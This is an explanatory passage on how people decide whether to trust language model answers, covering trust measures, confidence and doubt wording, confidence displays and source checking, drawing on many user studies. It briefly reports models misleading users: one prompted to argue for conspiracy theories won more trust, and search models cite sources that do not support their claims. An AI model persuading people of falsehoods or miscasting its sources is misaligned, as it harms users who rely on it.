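| Next 200 | 24 | 10 |
| Next 200 | 50 | 34 |
| Least confident 200 | 110 | 150 |

If at most 5% of the answers given may be wrong, the first system can answer about 46% of the questions and the second about 72%. The two models have equal knowledge, but the second withholds fewer correct answers. It gives roughly 680 right answers instead of 430, and its users face the same risk of error per answer.

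More knowledge helps too. Gemini 4 Carbon, tested on a set of questions with the easy ones removed, was right about as often as GPT-5.5 had been six months earlier and wrong about an eighth as often. Some of the difference in errors may come from corrections to the questions, but probably not most of it. A stricter cut-off always means fewer answers from a given model, but developers have sometimes reduced errors sharply from one generation to the next without losing right answers.

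## How do people decide whether to trust a model's answer?

Users benefit from a correct answer only if they accept it, and they are harmed most by a wrong answer when they believe it. Chat assistants usually don't display a confidence score, so users judge an answer by its wording, their knowledge of the subject and their past experience with the assistant.

### Ratings, acceptance and bets

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they infer it from what people say or do. The easiest way is to ask people to rate their trust, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100. But participants have nothing at stake when they give a rating, and it may reflect how pleasant or helpful the system seemed. A model that misleads people can even get better trust ratings than one that corrects them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*,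 had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. Those who heard arguments for it rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard arguments against it.

A second measure is whether people accept advice. In the clearest design, participants answer first, then see the advice and may change their answer. If they see the advice first, some of the answers that match it will be ones they would have given anyway. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether people rely on a system when it is right. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 questions. Someone who accepts 80 answers at random accepts about 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, while someone with perfect judgment accepts the 80 right ones. Both accept 80% of the answers, so researchers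 need to report acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately.

Bets put some money behind the judgment. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had participants decide whether a system's answer was right and then bet between 0 and 10 cents on that decision. If the decision has probability p of being right, a bet of b cents wins on average

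p × b − (1 − p) × b = b(2p − 1).

Average winnings are highest at b = 10 whenever p is above one half, so someone who cared only about average winnings would always bet the maximum. A bet of 6 cents therefore reflects caution about money as well as doubt about the answer. Participants who are sure an answer is wrong will also bet 10 cents, so the size of the bet measures how well people think they can judge the system, which is not quite the same as how much they trust it.

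People's reported trust and their behavior don't always change together. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants made better decisions when they could see the system's confidence, but their reported trust did not rise significantly. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and using it in a decision, which studies often conflate. One person may doubt an answer but use it because checking would take too long, while another may believe an answer but check it because an error would have serious consequences. On a questionnaire, the second person would report more trust, although only the first used an answer without checking it.

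### What readers can tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The table shows results for the 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations.

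| | Model's accuracy | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice exam questions | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice exam questions | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities were much more informative about which answers were right. On the exam questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably explains part of this overestimate. The researchers spread the questions across all levels of model confidence, so the models were wrong more often than usual, and a reader who expected their usual performance would have overestimated their accuracy. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUROC, which measures how well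 readers told right answers from wrong ones and doesn't depend on their average estimate.

The other 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had varied in certainty and length. They were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that expressed certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the shortest kind gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. The extra text didn't help participants judge the answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

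On the exam questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so overruling it slightly lowered their accuracy. Most participants had no specialist knowledge of the subjects. A doctor who disagreed with a model about a medical question would probably do better.

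### Speed, reputation and tone

People also draw conclusions from how an answer arrives and who they think gave it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with between 52 and 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched another agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as either a person or a robot, but generated its choices and response times the same way in both cases.

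Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46, although the two behaved identically. They inferred more confidence when either agent chose quickly or correctly. The result was similar when the agent was a "computer algorithm" that judged which of two countries had the larger population. When the algorithm judged emotions in photographs of faces, the difference between algorithm and person was no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, participants made a choice and then received advice. They changed their minds more often when an algorithm disagreed with them than when a person did.

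The last experiment tested whether beliefs about ability cause this effect. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still attributed more confidence to the one that had done better before.

People usually answer faster when they are sure, so speed is a sensible clue to a person's confidence. It may well mislead when applied to a language model, whose speed depends on the length of its answer, the load on the servers and whether it reasons first. A reasoning model that takes a minute can be more accurate than a small model that replies at once. An observer can also think that an agent is confident but wrong, and so not trust its answer.

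Tone also affects trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*, 477 people used an invented health assistant that gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. One version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while the other gave instant, impersonal replies. Participants trusted the friendlier version more, even when its information was false.

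Sundar's explanation is that conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment. The two versions differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Participants in Colombatto and Fleming's experiments judged slow responses to be less confident, so the friendly manner presumably outweighed any such effect here. The Oxford experiments found that fine-tuning a model to sound warmer can also raise its error rate, so warmth may lead people to trust a model more while making its answers less reliable.

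### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Advice from a model can also change whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. The results therefore don't measure how accurate AI advice usually is. GPT-5.5 and two other newer models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

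In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so a repeat of the experiment with 310 people used stored wrong answers instead. People declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

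| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third experiment, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth experiment, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth experiment, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth experiment, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth experiment, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

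Across the three groups with no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, while confidence rose. In the third experiment, participants with neither AI nor money at stake reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI, average confidence was 75.9, but participants got only 10% right.

Money made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and the share of right answers among those with AI rose in all three experiments. But money did not restore their willingness to decline questions. Because the penalty for a wrong answer equalled the reward for a right one, people should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. On the published averages, a participant would have lost between 3 and 8 cents over the six questions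 without AI and between 36 and 39 cents with it, compared with nothing for declining every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that, because the advice was usually wrong, relying on it can't have been sensible delegation. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and someone who expects a model to be right 80% of the time has good reason to take its advice. Without a penalty for errors, any guess is at least as good as declining to answer.

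The fall in right answers is stronger evidence of a problem, because it would not have happened if the advice had only filled gaps in people's knowledge. In at least 18 cases out of a hundred, people missed a question they would have got right without the advice. The researchers did not record whether participants looked things up elsewhere, so for some of them the model may have replaced a web search rather than their own memory. It is also untested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. With such advice, answering more questions would mostly be an improvement.

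### Trust after confident errors

All of these experiments measure trust in a model whose record the participants don't know. The betting game shows how trust changes as people learn that record. Each participant judged 60 answers from a simulated system. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know the answers and could judge them only by the system's stated confidence and past results. After each bet, they learned whether the system had been right.

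In its normal state, the system was right 70% of the time. It showed confidence of 45% to 85% for right answers and 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this calibrated, but the average confidence was only about 57%, so by the usual definition the system was underconfident. Its confidence scores still separated right answers from wrong ones extremely well, with an AUROC of about 0.96, far better than most real language models achieve. The best possible rule for accepting answers would have been right about 91% of the time, and the control group was right 89% of the time. This suggests that people who get immediate feedback learn to use even a miscalibrated score very well.

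After ten normal answers, a second group saw five wrong ones in a row, each with a confidence between 70% and 100%. The system then behaved normally for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet 5 cents on average, while the control group bet 7, and judged the answers correctly 78% of the time. A third group instead saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. Their bets fell less, but their winnings fell almost as much. After those five questions, the control group won 5.2 cents per question, the third group 4.2 and the group that had seen confident errors 4.0.

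The researchers also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 147 cents |
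| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 118 cents |

The drop in bets after a single error was not statistically significant. After three or more errors, bets hardly recovered by the end of the game.

Slow recovery may be rational. By the last question, a participant in the five-error group had seen about 19 answers with confidence above 70%, five of them wrong, while a participant in the control group had seen about 16, all of them right. The five-error group's record justifies less trust, and its participants had no indication that the fault was over.

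Distrust also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors affected only mathematics or only trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. Someone who catches an assistant inventing a court case may become more doubtful of its medical answers. This is sensible if the errors have a common cause, such as a tendency to guess, but otherwise it leads people to disregard good answers.

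Participants' past experience influenced their bets a good deal. A program that predicted each bet from the displayed confidence alone was off by 2.9 cents on average, compared with 2.0 cents when it also used the participant's earlier bets and judgments.

### Rejecting right answers

People can err by distrusting a model as well as by trusting it. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it performs at least as well as a person. Colombatto and Fleming's participants instead followed the algorithm more readily, so whether people trust too much or too little probably depends on the task and on what they have seen the system do.

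The way a system states its confidence can also affect whether people accept its advice. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente et al., 2026) found in a user study that miscalibrated and low-confidence recommendations led people to reject even accurate suggestions. People also found the system more useful when its confidence was high. Making a model sound more doubtful may therefore prevent some misplaced trust, but users may also rate it lower and reject some good advice.

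The harm scepticism does depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a reader rejects 60% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers rejected, per 100 | Right answers rejected, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 5 |
| 80% | 12 | 8 |
| 95% | 3 | 9.5 |

The reader's scepticism is clearly worthwhile with the weakest model. With the strongest, the reader rejects three right answers for every wrong one, which makes sense only if errors are very harmful or the reader can quickly check the rejected answers. People who formed their habits on an older chatbot may therefore be too suspicious of a newer one.

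### Laboratory tasks and everyday questions

For the same reason, the experiments are hard to apply to everyday use. The models Steyvers and colleagues tested were wrong on 37% to 50% of the selected questions, and the one Marcoccia and colleagues used was wrong on nearly all of them. Researchers can use such tests to learn whether people notice errors, but not whether people trust current assistants too much overall, because few everyday questions are that hard for a current model.

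Feedback also differs between the betting game and everyday use. Players learned the truth within seconds, 60 times in under seven minutes on average. Someone who asks an assistant about a historical date may never find out that the answer was wrong, in which case the error can't reduce their trust. Dhuliawala and colleagues add that people often use such tools in bursts, and that the time between uses may soften their reaction to the errors they do notice.

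Most of the experiments also gave participants little chance to check answers. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues switched from real trivia questions to invented ones because some participants cheated by looking up the answers to win more money. Outside the laboratory, looking up a doubtful answer would be the right response. In the health experiment, half of the participants who had a free choice checked the information. Studies that prevent checking may therefore exaggerate how often people are misled, although the other half of those participants didn't check.

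The stakes were small, at most 10 cents per question, and the participants had not chosen the questions. People who ask about their own illness or tax return have more reason to be careful and may know more about the details. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards, or a risk to someone's reputation, might have made more people say "I don't know". However, most participants knew little about the subject, which is realistic because people often ask a chat model a question for that reason.

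## Does showing uncertainty or sources help people rely on the right answers?

A chat assistant can make its answers easier to judge by stating its uncertainty in words, showing a confidence score or linking to sources. These signals work if people accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. A rise or fall in overall trust doesn't show whether they work.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and that when it shows neither uncertainty nor sources, its users accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

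| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| Makes people warier of every answer | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Helps people tell the answers apart | 76 | 6 | 82 |

Both displays lead people to accept fewer answers, but only the second helps everybody. People who become warier of all answers reject eight right ones to avoid two wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

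### Doubt in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw an AI search engine's answer to each question, with links. The researchers based these answers on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were right. In one group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". In another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…". The table shows how often participants' own answers were right.

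| | AI was right | AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

(The figures are estimates from statistical models, so the last column isn't the exact average of the other two.)

In an exploratory analysis that separated right from wrong AI answers, first-person doubt helped people reject wrong answers, and they accepted at least as many right ones. The overall gain from impersonal doubt was not statistically significant. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person doubt still did much worse than people who had no AI, probably in part because they looked less for themselves. Participants with no AI reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those who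 saw AI answers with no expression of doubt.

People without AI did best overall, mainly because this AI was wrong half the time. The figures in the table imply that, if people reacted the same way to a better system, they would do better with plain AI answers than with their own research once the AI was right on more than about 75% of questions. If the AI expressed doubt in the first person, 58% would be enough.

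The participants' comments suggest why the first-person wording had more effect. About 21% of those who saw it attributed the doubt to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal wording, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. But first-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system. Their average willingness was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for answers without doubt. A company that judged the wording by how much customers wanted to use the product might remove the version that helped them most.

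The phrase that introduces an answer can strongly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 judgments, and the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance.

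The same phrase can also affect reliance differently in different contexts. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game in which they saw a question and only the opening words of an AI agent's reply. They could either rely on the hidden answer and gain or lose points, or look it up later for no points. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants. People relied on moderately confident phrases, such as "I think it's", about five percentage points more often when the agent otherwise sounded unsure than when it otherwise sounded certain. They relied on such phrases for 58.5% of mathematics questions and 49.6% of law questions. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by only 1.7% on average.

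These effects are modest compared with the effect of the phrase itself. People relied on the most confident phrases about 95% of the time and on the least confident about 10%. A developer can expect users to tell roughly how sure a model is from its wording, but can't assume that "pretty sure" always means the same percentage. The game hid the answers, so it shows how people read the phrases but not whether the phrases help them choose right answers.

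### Training a model to inform its readers

Most calibration training deals with one short answer and one confidence score. A biography or a medical note contains many claims, and its readers may later use it to answer a question the writer didn't foresee. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore define a text as calibrated for a reader if the forecasts the reader makes after reading it are calibrated.

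The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model combined them into one summary that included statements of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band as the answer to a music question, the summary expressed about 90% confidence in that answer. The small model then learned to imitate these summaries.

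The second stage was reinforcement learning. A program that stood in for a human reader took a paragraph and a related question, listed the possible answers and gave each a probability. The writing model then received

reward = ln(probability that the reader gave to the right answer).

Suppose condition A has a 60% chance of being the right diagnosis and condition B has a 40% chance. A paragraph that leads the reader to exactly those probabilities scores 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67 on average. One that leads the reader to be 99% sure of A averages −1.85, because its score is very low when the answer is B. The logarithmic penalty discussed earlier could reward deliberate errors, but this score does not, because a deliberately wrong paragraph only lowers the probability that the reader gives to the right answer.

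Readers of the resulting text, both human and simulated, made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of text from a version trained only to be factually correct, and their accuracy was similar or better. The training used only trivia questions, but the improvement carried over to science questions and biographies in tests with simulated readers.

Band and colleagues told readers to ignore their prior knowledge and forecast from the text alone. This is a good way to test whether the text conveys the right probabilities, but it doesn't show whether a doctor who combines the text with their own knowledge would choose better treatments.

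### Confidence figures and labels

People interpret numerical confidence scores in different ways, as they do verbal ones. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some thought 85% confidence meant an 85% probability that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact.

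The same researchers then showed 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot each of a conversation about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or clearly wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day or to start the drug at 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

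Participants who saw some form of confidence display rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and wrong answers at 3.62. Answers shown with high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those shown with low confidence 3.62. The confidence level shown therefore affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right. Its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so showing high confidence raised the ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones.

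These differences are small, and the ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no display. Labels produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, though most interviewees had preferred percentages. Participants also rated the medical answers lower than the others for accuracy and trust.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, and the differences in trust between the displays disappeared. This is only weak evidence against the displays, because a confidence label has to help people before they know whether the answer is right. Participants who had seen high confidence also lost more trust on average than those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly, which agrees with the lasting drop in bets after confident errors in the betting game.

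Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured people's decisions, whereas the previous experiment measured only their impressions. They had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A control group saw only the answers.

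More detailed displays of uncertainty didn't make people more careful. Highlighting words increased agreement with the AI. Scores for whole answers and for steps didn't, but they made participants less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also less often searched the internet or opened the links, perhaps because studying the diagram of the argument felt like checking the answer. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The highlighting was based on token probabilities and the scores on the model's stated confidence, so this difference may explain some of the results.

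### Do people check the sources?

Sources, unlike a confidence figure, can in principle let users find out whether a claim is true. Liao and Sundar's experiment on friendly health chatbots, reported in *Chat but Verify*, also tested whether inviting people to check would protect them from false claims. The 477 participants saw one of four versions. One had no means of checking, and another had only a small icon that warned of possible errors. A third required participants to press a button that checked the evidence before they could continue, and the fourth made the button optional.

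McVerry reports that the warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to press it did so. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the version that required people to press the button is better evidence that checking itself lowers trust. But every claim in the experiment was false, so lower trust was always the right response, and the results can't show whether people would have kept believing a true claim after checking it.

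Surveys suggest that many people rarely open sources. The Brussels Times reports a British survey by the Association of Online Publishers in which 26% of users clicked on the links in a chatbot's answer, compared with 34% for Google's AI search mode and 41% for ordinary search results. The association's members have an interest in the subject because they want people to visit their sites, but experiments also find that people often leave links unopened. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a link on about a third of the questions, yet said they had used the linked sources on about two-thirds. One participant said they assumed the AI's answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

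The name of a source can therefore influence people who never open it. In the British survey, 90% believed the chatbot if they recognised its source as trustworthy, 25% if they considered it neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and 10% if they considered it untrustworthy. Relying on a source's reputation makes sense only if the source supports the claim, and search models often cite real sources that don't support their claims. A link to a respected hospital could therefore make a false claim more believable. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the relevant passage next to the claim, which would make checking easier.

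People also don't necessarily check the answers that most need it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded the websites that 199 people visited while they answered six obscure questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. People who know how to use several AI systems may differ in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that consulting another system made them more accurate.

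Good confidence estimates could help people focus their checking on the answers most likely to be wrong, as in the earlier example of the company that reviewed only its riskiest queries. But this works only if people act on the estimates they see, and experiments so far give little reason to assume they will.

### Judging confidence by people's decisions

Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to this last step. They reviewed 40 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty that were explicitly meant to help users, and 22 sets of test questions used in at least two of the papers on these methods. Fifteen of the sets were multiple-choice. Only two resembled a real task, used realistic questions and were hard enough for people to need help, and none involved decisions with harmful consequences.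 Only 10 of the 19 methods that learn from labelled examples had been tested on unfamiliar kinds of question.

They propose an experiment that compares three groups: people given advice with a measure of its uncertainty, people given the advice alone, and people given no advice. Kim and colleagues used this design and found that people did better when the AI expressed doubt in the first person than when it gave plain answers. They did not find that people with the AI did better than people without it. A calibration score for the model could not have shown either result.

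Devic and colleagues also argue that calibrated figures may not be the best ones to show, citing a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people performed better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. One plausible explanation is that people who give advice too little weight do better if the figure overstates its reliability. But the right adjustment would depend on the reader. Showing 90% for answers that are right 75% of the time may help someone who habitually discounts advice from machines, but mislead someone who takes the figure literally. The cited results also mostly concern older systems that chose from fixed options, without the persuasive text of a chatbot.

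Devic and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that researchers should perfect the technical scores before they turn to users. They reply that explainable AI began this way, and researchers later found that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. The second is that experiments with people are slow and expensive. They reply that the harm from releasing a misleading system outweighs the time and money saved, citing a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that performed so poorly in use that staff tried to keep it out of their decisions.

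A stronger reply is that no display can show people which answers to accept if the confidence behind it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so their results can be used to illustrate this roughly. The table estimates how accurate people would have been if the doubt had appeared only on wrong answers or only on right ones, assuming they would have reacted to each phrase in the same way.

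| | Doubt only on wrong answers | Doubt at random | Doubt only on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt | 72% | 69% | 66% |
| Impersonal doubt | 71% | 65% | 58% |

On the same basis, people who saw no expressions of doubt were right 61% of the time. Misplaced impersonal doubt would therefore have been worse than none. First-person doubt would have helped even when misplaced, apparently because it also made people more careful about the other answers. So a display with uninformative confidence can still do some good, but only by making people more cautious in general, and with a more accurate model that caution would lead them to reject more right answers.

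Experiments with people are still needed despite the reply, because users can misread a model's confidence even when it is informative, as the different readings of "85%" show. But the reply suggests checking the model first. A developer can easily test whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using answers that have already been marked. If it does, an experiment with people can show which display lets them use it.
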